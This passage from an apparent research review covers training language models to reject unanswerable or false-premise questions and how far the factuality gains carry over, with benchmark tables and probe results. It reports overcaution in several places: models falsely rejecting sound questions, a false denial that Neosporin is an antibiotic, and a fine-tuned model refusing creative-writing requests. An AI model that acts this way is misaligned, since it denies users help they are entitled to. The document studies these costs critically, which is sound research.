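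Zhu and colleagues still count CRaFT as an improvement because its score rose on every test. To calculate the score, they multiply the wrong answers by the original model's ratio of correct to wrong answers, then subtract the result from the correct answers. A model that declined questions at random would score zero, so the rise from 20 to 34 on MMLU suggests that CRaFT made the model better at choosing which questions to decline. But compared with the usual labels, it reduced correct answers by 10.6 points and wrong answers by 12 points, a trade-off many users would not want.

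### Confidence and answerability

Filtering questions by the model's certainty makes sense for trivia, but Wagner's CREPE results suggest that it would help little with questions that contain false premises. He also tested the same five models on SelfAware, a benchmark that mixes ordinary factual questions with ones that have no definite answer. He compared each model's confidence in its answer with the output of a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal state at the end of the question. The table gives the average signals for Gemma 2 2B, in standard deviations from the mean.

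| Type of question | Confidence in the answer | Internal signal of answerability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answerable, answered correctly | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Answerable, answered wrongly | −0.23 | 0.86 |
| Unanswerable | −0.05 | −0.90 |

Confidence separates correct answers from the rest, but it doesn't separate wrong answers from answers to unanswerable questions. The internal signal separates answerable questions from unanswerable ones, but is only weakly related to whether the answer is correct. The other four models showed a similar pattern. Their internal states also contained information about correctness, especially in the larger models, but extracting it required a separate probe.

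The probes separated answerable from unanswerable SelfAware questions with a score of 0.97 to 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is misleadingly high, because a classifier given only the questions' words reached 0.87. On CREPE, where both kinds of question come from the same forum, the probes scored 0.69 to 0.73 and the words alone 0.59. When asked directly whether a premise was false, the models scored 0.43 to 0.67. So the models hold some, but not much, information about false premises that their answers don't reflect.

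Wagner then used the probe to decide when a model should check premises. He took 120 false-premise and 120 sound questions from CREPE and tried adding an instruction to point out any false assumption to three sets of them: every question, a random 35%, and the 35% with the most suspect probe scores.

| Questions with the instruction | Llama 3.1 8B: false premises contested | Llama 3.1 8B: sound questions contested | Qwen2.5 7B: false premises contested | Qwen2.5 7B: sound questions contested |
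| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All | 74% | 57% | 76% | 78% |
| Random 35% | 26% | 20% | 27% | 27% |
| 35% chosen by the probe | 42% | 14% | 41% | 16% |

With the instruction on every question, Qwen contested sound questions slightly more often than faulty ones. The probe made both models much more selective, although they also missed more false premises. But false premises are uncommon, so even a more selective model can contest more sound questions than faulty ones. If 13% of questions have a false premise, Llama with the probe would contest about 55 false premises and 122 sound questions per 1,000, so 69% of its challenges would be wrong, compared with 84% without the probe.

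Neither model was specifically trained to reject questions. A developer could put the same kind of probe in front of a fine-tuned model, but Wagner did not test that.

### When a false rejection is worth its cost

Some needless rejections may be acceptable if they prevent much worse errors. If a patient asks how to prepare for a treatment that doesn't work, answering as if it did could do serious harm, while a needless objection may only require another message. Yang and colleagues make a similar case for their most cautious model, which they think users can trust most even though it declines more questions that it could answer.

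A short calculation shows when this reply is right. Suppose that a model gives a probability *q* that a question's premise is false. Let *M* be the cost of answering a question with a false premise, and *F* the cost of rejecting a sound one. Rejecting has the lower expected cost when

*q* × *M* > (1 − *q*) × *F*, or *q* > *F*/(*F* + *M*)

If wrongly rejecting a question is as bad as missing a false premise, the model should reject a question when its premise is more likely false than true. If missing a false premise is 19 times as bad, the threshold falls to a 5% chance that the premise is false. For questions exactly at that threshold, 19 in 20 rejections would be mistakes, but the policy would still be the best one. If a false rejection is four times as bad as a missed false premise, as it might be in casual conversation, the threshold rises to 80%.

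When a model can't separate the two kinds of question well, a low threshold makes it reject many sound questions. Wagner set thresholds on the probes so that models would answer no more than 15% of CREPE's false-premise questions. The threshold passed a statistical check of that limit on four of the five models, but those four would then answer only 9% to 25% of the sound questions.

The reply also holds only if false rejections do little harm, which depends on what the model tells the user. When told to check premises, Llama objected to one sound question by claiming that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is not an antibiotic. In medicine, a false correction like that could be as harmful as a missed false premise. Saying "I can't confirm that" does less harm, so a model can reasonably express doubt on weaker evidence than it needs for a flat denial. Thakur and colleagues add that the reader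 matters, since a player who has just seen copper horse armour in the game will know that the model is wrong to deny it exists, but an AI agent acting on the response may not.

No single threshold fixed during training can suit every use. Kalai and colleagues say the ideal penalty for errors might reflect the likely harm, but that this is impractical because the harm varies by problem, application and user group. They prefer to state the threshold in the prompt.

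Models only partly follow such instructions. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), when the prompt set no threshold, Gemma 27B declined to answer about half the time at a confidence of 38.6%. When the prompt did set one, the model gave too little weight to its confidence: a one-point rise in confidence offset only about a 0.66-point rise in the threshold. A developer who wants a particular balance of errors would therefore have to measure how the model responds to each stated threshold and adjust the instruction to match.

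## Do the gains carry over to other factuality tasks?

The gains carry over only partly. A model that improves by 25 points on the kind of question it trained on may improve by less than one point on a different factual task. Training a model to answer more accurately also doesn't reliably teach it to reject faulty questions, and can make it worse at rejecting them.

### Three kinds of transfer

A model trained to reject questions about invented terms such as "information cascade flux" might also get better at rejecting other faulty questions, such as the one about the 1916 marathon. That would show that it had learned to look for faults, not just to react to unfamiliar phrases. Testing this requires unanswerable questions built by a different method, along with matching answerable questions to check whether the model simply rejects more questions of every kind.

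The model might also get better at declining short, sound questions that it would get wrong, such as the one about Kalai's birthday. These questions have no flaw to detect, so the model has to detect when its own answer is likely to be wrong. Wagner's results give reason to doubt that the training would help with this, because his models carried largely separate signals for whether a question was answerable and whether their answer was correct. Phi-4 suggests that gains don't necessarily carry over in the other direction either. It learned to decline many SimpleQA questions but still sometimes invented biographies for unknown names.

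Finally, the model's long answers might become more accurate. If someone asks for a biography of a minor politician, rejecting the question would usually be unhelpful, but the model should leave out the dates and offices it is unsure of. An improvement would show that the model can be cautious about single claims as well as whole questions.

### HypoTermInstruct: a large gain at home, a small one away

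Many studies of long answers use FActScore, a measure from 2023. A language model splits each answer into short claims, such as "she was born in 1950" and "she was a lawyer", and checks each claim against a source such as Wikipedia. An answer with 20 claims, 12 of them supported, scores 60%. The tested model's score is the average over all its answers.

FActScore penalises errors but not omissions, so two safe sentences can score higher than two informative pages with a few mistakes. Some studies also count a refusal as fully supported, which gives a perfect score to a model that never answers.

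Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel used this measure in the largest controlled test of transfer. They ran 400 pairs of SFT runs, each pair matched on model, settings and number of examples. One run in each pair used examples from seven general instruction datasets, and the other replaced about 13% of those examples with HypoTermInstruct's questions about real and invented terms. Each row of the table gives the median change across 100 pairs, in percentage points.

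| Model | Invented terms | FActScore | MMLU | Safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | +0.19 | +0.39 | −0.26 | −1.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | +1.15 | +0.86 | −0.26 | −0.58 |
| Gemma 3 4B, base | +24.95 | +0.69 | −0.35 | −2.29 |
| Gemma 3 4B, instruction-tuned | +25.91 | +0.61 | −0.31 | −0.46 |

The invented-term scores come from the project's own test. The gains on this test and on FActScore are statistically significant for all four models, but the FActScore gains are small. In biographies of 40 claims each, a gain of 0.6 points means about one fewer false claim in every four biographies.

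The instruction-tuned Gemma gained over 20 times as much as the instruction-tuned Llama on invented terms, but less on FActScore. If biographies became more accurate because the models learned to admit ignorance of a term, Gemma should have gained far more on FActScore too. The FActScore gain may therefore have another cause. For example, three much larger models wrote the HypoTermInstruct responses, which may be better than the general examples they replaced. A third set of runs could test this by adding only the responses to sound questions, which come from the same models but contain no admissions of ignorance.

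Shorter answers don't explain the typical gain. The median length of answers to the FActScore questions changed by between −3.2% and +0.7%, and it didn't change for the instruction-tuned Llama, which gained most. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel give one example in which the answer was much shorter, but they took it from the pair of runs with the largest difference in score, so it is unlikely to be typical. Asked for a biography of the singer Liam Payne, the model trained with HypoTermInstruct stopped after 12 claims, 83% of which had support. Its control wrote 49 claims, invented a film career and scored about 10%. They suggest that the first model stopped where its knowledge ran out.

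Training caused little false rejection. On sound questions, in which both terms were real, the share of answers that claimed not to know something rose by 0.1 to 0.2 points for Llama and 1.4 to 1.8 points for Gemma. The gains seem to justify this increase for Gemma, though not obviously for Llama.

Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel also report that the models became more responsive overall, because fewer answers ignored the terms in the question. This result is less convincing because they checked for the exact terms, and every training response contains both. The models may have learned only to repeat the question's wording.

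The losses on MMLU were small, and significant for only two of the four models. Safety scores fell significantly for the base models but not for the instruction-tuned ones. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel suggest that the base models learned to be as helpful as possible whenever their confidence was high, even when a request was harmful. Another possibility is that the swap removed some examples of safety refusals from the general data. The researchers expect later safety training to reverse the drop, but did not test this.

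The project's probes give another reason to expect limited transfer. After the model was trained with HypoTermInstruct, a simple classifier could use the model's internal state to tell real terms from invented ones more accurately, especially in the later layers. The direction it used was nearly unrelated to the one that separates easy questions from hard ones, with average cosine similarities between −0.015 and 0.020, where 0 means unrelated.

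Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel see this as good news, because a model can then learn to admit ignorance without losing knowledge. But if the signal for an unfamiliar term is largely unrelated to the signal for a hard question, strengthening one may not help with the other. The similarities are about what one would expect between random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions, so they are not evidence that training actively kept the two signals apart.

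### F-DPO and the limits of multiple choice

Preference data can make a model less factual, because judges often prefer a fluent answer to a correct one. Chaduvula and colleagues give the example of a question about the capital of Australia. A judge might prefer a confident sentence naming Sydney to the single word "Canberra", and standard DPO would then make the wrong answer more probable.

F-DPO corrects this in two steps, after GPT-4o-mini has labelled every response as factual or hallucinated. It first swaps the chosen and rejected responses when only the chosen one is hallucinated, which Chaduvula and colleagues call label flipping. It then adds a margin λ to strengthen the training signal from pairs in which only the rejected response is hallucinated.

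A language model added two or three subtle errors to correct responses so that there would be enough contrasting pairs. Of the final 45,000 pairs, 20,000 contain one factual and one hallucinated response, 15,000 contain two factual responses, and 10,000 contain two hallucinated ones.

The next table shows how Qwen2.5 14B did on 500 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA. "Factual SFT" uses only responses labelled as factual.

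| Training | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None beyond the released model | 0.500 |
| SFT | 0.371 |
| Standard DPO | 0.472 |
| F-DPO | 0.585 |
| Factual SFT | 0.393 |
| Factual SFT, then standard DPO | 0.452 |
| Factual SFT, then F-DPO | 0.561 |

F-DPO's gain of 8.5 points is probably too large to be due to chance, but the 2.8-point drop after standard DPO could be. Both kinds of SFT lowered accuracy by more than 10 points, and F-DPO more than made up the loss when it followed factual SFT. A second multiple-choice score, which should measure something different, is identical to this one for every method, so the scoring may contain an error.

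Even a correct multiple-choice score wouldn't measure rejection, because the model doesn't write an answer. The test checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to the true answer on a list than to the false ones. A model can rank the listed answers correctly and still make something up when it has to write its own. It also can't reject a question unless a suitable rejection is on the list. F-DPO's training resembles this test, since the model learned to prefer correct text to text with planted errors.

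The improvement largely did not carry over when the models wrote their own answers. On AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, GPT-4o-mini rated the factuality of Qwen2.5 14B at an average of 8.88 out of 10 before F-DPO and 8.83 after it. For Qwen3 8B, the hallucination rate fell from 42.4% to 8.4% on the project's own test but rose from 1.7% to 3.0% on AlpacaEval, where the low starting rate left little room for improvement. F-DPO also raised the hallucination rate of the small Gemma 2 2B on the project's own test, from 9.8% to 11.6%.

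### Does training for accuracy improve rejection?

Two earlier methods shaped the work on accuracy. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023) introduced FactTune, which samples several long answers from a model, checks their claims and uses DPO to favour the more accurate answers. *FLAME* (2024) also changed SFT. For questions that need factual knowledge, it trains the model on its own responses instead of human-written ones, because learning to reproduce unfamiliar facts may teach a model to make facts up.

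Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Self-Memory Alignment* that long answers give a noisy training signal, because their claims are hard to judge and the score depends partly on length. They train on short encyclopedia questions instead. The model answers each question eight times with high randomness, a second model checks the answers against the known correct one, and DPO trains the first model to prefer its correct answers to its wrong ones. The published version, *Exploring the Generalizability of Factual Hallucination Mitigation via Enhancing Precise Knowledge Utilization* (2025), calls this method PKUE.

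The table compares PKUE, trained on 24,000 questions, with reproductions of the two older methods. The average change is calculated across six benchmarks, including the short questions, TruthfulQA and a general test of Chinese-language skills.

| Training | Qwen2 7B: short questions | Qwen2 7B: average change | Baichuan 1: short questions | Baichuan 1: average change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
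| None | 56.3% | – | 48.2% | – |
| FLAME | 55.2% | 0.0 | 51.2% | +0.9 |
| FactTune | 56.2% | +0.2 | 50.4% | −0.7 |
| PKUE | 58.8% | +2.2 | 57.4% | +3.9 |

PKUE improved both models on all six benchmarks, so training models to recall short facts seems to help with other factual tasks. This is probably because the models had already learned more facts than they usually recalled. Baichuan 1 answered many more questions correctly when given eight varied attempts instead of one.

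But PKUE's training pairs may discourage the model from rejecting questions. The checking rules count "I don't know" as wrong, so an admission of ignorance can become a rejected response but never a chosen one. A question that the model never answers correctly produces no pair, so the model isn't trained to recognise what it doesn't know. PKUE could therefore make a model more accurate but less likely to admit ignorance. Its benchmarks would not reveal this, because none of them compares unanswerable questions with matched answerable ones.

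Dong and colleagues' evaluation of FAITH comes a little closer to testing rejection, because its "truthfulness" score counts both correct answers to known questions and correct refusals of unknown ones. During training, the prompt includes a description in words of whether the model seems to know the answer and whether its answers are consistent.

On the three datasets used in training, Llama 3 8B averaged 45.7% for truthfulness after SFT and PPO, compared with 38.2% after ordinary SFT. On WebQuestions, which was not used in training, it scored 33.8% and 31.2% respectively, so about a third of the gain carried over. For Mistral 7B, about half did. These figures exclude FAITH's final step, in which another model corrects the answers using retrieved passages.

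Even so, the gain probably has little to do with refusals, and the model seems to have improved mainly by answering known questions better. Precision here means the share of known questions that the model answers correctly. More correct refusals would raise truthfulness relative to precision, but on TriviaQA, Llama's truthfulness was 74% of its precision after ordinary SFT and 72% after FAITH.

### A direct test on unanswerable questions

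Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tested accuracy and rejection on the same models. They fine-tuned Qwen3 4B on about 3,500 questions with human-written responses, and compared the original responses with several rewritten versions. Their own method, Recall Rewrite, removes facts that the base model doesn't know:

1. GPT-5 mini splits each response into claims and writes five questions about each factual claim.
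2. The base model answers each question twice.
3. A claim counts as known if at least two of its questions get a supporting answer and no more than two get a contradicting one.
4. GPT-5 mini removes the unknown claims. If too little remains, it replaces the whole response with a refusal.

One original response correctly states that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. The base model gave 27% in all ten of its answers, so the rewritten response omits the figure. Another response correctly attributes a lyric to the Beatles' "Dear Prudence". The base model always named a U2 song, so the rewritten response says it has insufficient information. Overall, the method removed about a fifth of the factual claims and turned 302 of the 3,467 responses into refusals.

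The comparison also includes UNIT (Wu and colleagues, 2025), which removes claims that the model gives a low probability, and FLAME's change to SFT. The next table shows results on 500 biography requests and on UnknownBench. UnknownBench has equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions in three groups: false premises from FalseQA, invented concepts, and search queries with a noun replaced by an invented word. In the last three columns, the first figure is the share of unanswerable questions rejected, and the second is the share of answerable questions falsely rejected. The false rejection rates are derived from the paper's precision and recall.

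| SFT responses | Biographies declined | Biography claims supported | False premises | Invented concepts | Invented nouns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 4 | 36% | 57% / 12% | 44% / 12% | 51% / 24% |
| FLAME | 6 | 34% | 56% / 12% | 44% / 13% | 53% / 25% |
| UNIT | 3 | 45% | 59% / 17% | 38% / 14% | 62% / 32% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 56% | 64% / 23% | 66% / 27% | 79% / 47% |

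FLAME changed almost nothing. UNIT shows that accuracy can improve while rejection gets worse. It raised the share of supported claims by 9 points without increasing refusals, and the number of supported claims barely changed, but the model rejected fewer questions about invented concepts and falsely rejected more sound ones.

Recall Rewrite made the model reject more unanswerable questions in every group, but roughly doubled the false rejections. Becker and colleagues point out that it has the highest F1 in all three groups, but F1 favours models that reject a lot, so the gap between correct and false rejections is more informative. That gap grew from 32 to 40 points for invented concepts and from 27 to 32 for invented nouns, but shrank from 45 to 42 for false premises. This makes sense, because removing unknown facts teaches a model to stay within the facts it can recall, but not to check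 a question's premise against them.

Recall Rewrite adds refusals to the training data, so those refusals alone might explain the change in rejection. A further experiment tests this by keeping the same number of questions, refusals (302) and other responses (1,777), while varying which factual claims the other responses contain. When the base model knew all the claims, the trained model declined to write 214 of the 500 biographies. It declined 13 when half the claims were known and 4 when none were. On UnknownBench, the models trained with half or none of the claims known rejected questions with invented concepts or nouns about as rarely as the model trained with ordinary SFT, and less selectively.

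This is the best evidence that training for accuracy can help rejection. The same number of refusals had very different effects depending on whether the other responses stated facts the model didn't know. Developers therefore have reason to check both the ordinary answers and the rejections in an SFT mixture, since thousands of answers beyond the model's knowledge could undo the effect of a few hundred good refusals. Checking the answers needn't be expensive, as Recall Rewrite cost about $44 in model fees for this dataset. However, the experiment covers only one model and one dataset, and the responses with only unknown claims were also somewhat shorter.

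### Checking, caution or shorter answers?

A model's score could improve because it has learned a general habit of checking, because it has become more cautious about everything, or simply because it writes less. If it has learned to check, it should reject more faulty questions without rejecting more sound ones. If it has become more cautious, it should also decline questions it could answer, including some that have little to do with facts. If it only writes less, the number of true claims and the number of false claims should fall by about the same proportion.

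The next table lists controls that help to separate these explanations.

| Control | What it helps to rule out | Studies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sound questions like the faulty ones | General caution | HypoTermInstruct, Recall Rewrite |
| Length of answers or number of true claims | Writing less | HypoTermInstruct, Recall Rewrite |
| Comparing only subjects that both models describe | Declining the hard subjects | Recall Rewrite |
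| Fixed number of refusals in training | An effect of the refusals alone | Recall Rewrite |
| Separate rating of helpfulness | Very short or evasive answers | F-DPO, PKUE |

Controlling for refusals considerably reduces Recall Rewrite's gain. Its FActScore on biographies was 76.4, compared with 34.1 after ordinary SFT, but refusals count as fully supported, and the model declined to write half of the biographies. Without the refusals, its score is about 52.

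Even that comparison is unfair, because the people the Recall Rewrite model still described are better known. For the 248 people whom both models described, the ordinary model averaged 14.7 true claims and 15.6 false ones, while the Recall Rewrite model averaged 10.3 and 8.0. The share of true claims therefore rose from 49% to 56%, a gain of about 7 or 8 points rather than 42.

The model lost 30% of its true claims but 49% of its false ones, so it didn't just drop claims at random. It may have learned to leave out doubtful claims. Stopping earlier could also explain the difference, if errors are more common in the obscure details near the end of a biography. Cutting the ordinary model's biographies to the same length and scoring them again would help separate these explanations.

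The fine-tuned model mostly declined to write biographies that the ordinary model got wrong. It declined 252, of which the ordinary model had written 248. In 224 of those, fewer than 40% of the claims were true. The ordinary model was mostly correct about only one of the people, President Lula of Brazil.

The refusals were less selective when the subjects were more varied. Eight of the 55 refusals concerned subjects that the ordinary model handled well, such as the drug Lovenox, about which all 21 of its claims had support. The Recall Rewrite model also refused 30 of the 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, mostly requests for creative writing. These refusals look like general caution. Mistakes in the training data may have contributed, because GPT-5 mini sometimes replaced a good response with a refusal even though it had removed no claims. One such response answered a logic puzzle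 about whether someone who had eaten no food could have eaten pizza.

General preference training can produce a similar shift. Becker and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, an open model whose developers publish a version from each training stage. It declined 9 of the 500 biographies after SFT and 200 after DPO, while the share of supported biography claims rose from 31% to 46%. On the wider range of subjects, where it declined far fewer requests, the share went from 78% to 77%. Much of the apparent gain on biographies may therefore come from declining to describe obscure people.

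DPO can also pick up on differences in style. Zhang and colleagues found that Baichuan 1's accuracy on the short questions rose from 48% to 58% when it had generated both responses in each pair, but fell to 5% when the chosen responses were GPT-4's short reference answers and the rejected ones were its own. The chosen answers were correct in both cases, so their correctness can't explain the drop. If a factuality score improves after DPO on brief rejections and long hallucinations, it therefore needs to be checked for effects of length and style.

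HypoTermInstruct is the clearest case where neither shorter answers nor widespread false rejection explains the typical result, but it gains less than one point on long answers. Recall Rewrite had a larger effect and better separated real concepts from invented ones, but it separated true premises from false ones slightly less well. A general habit of checking should have improved both.
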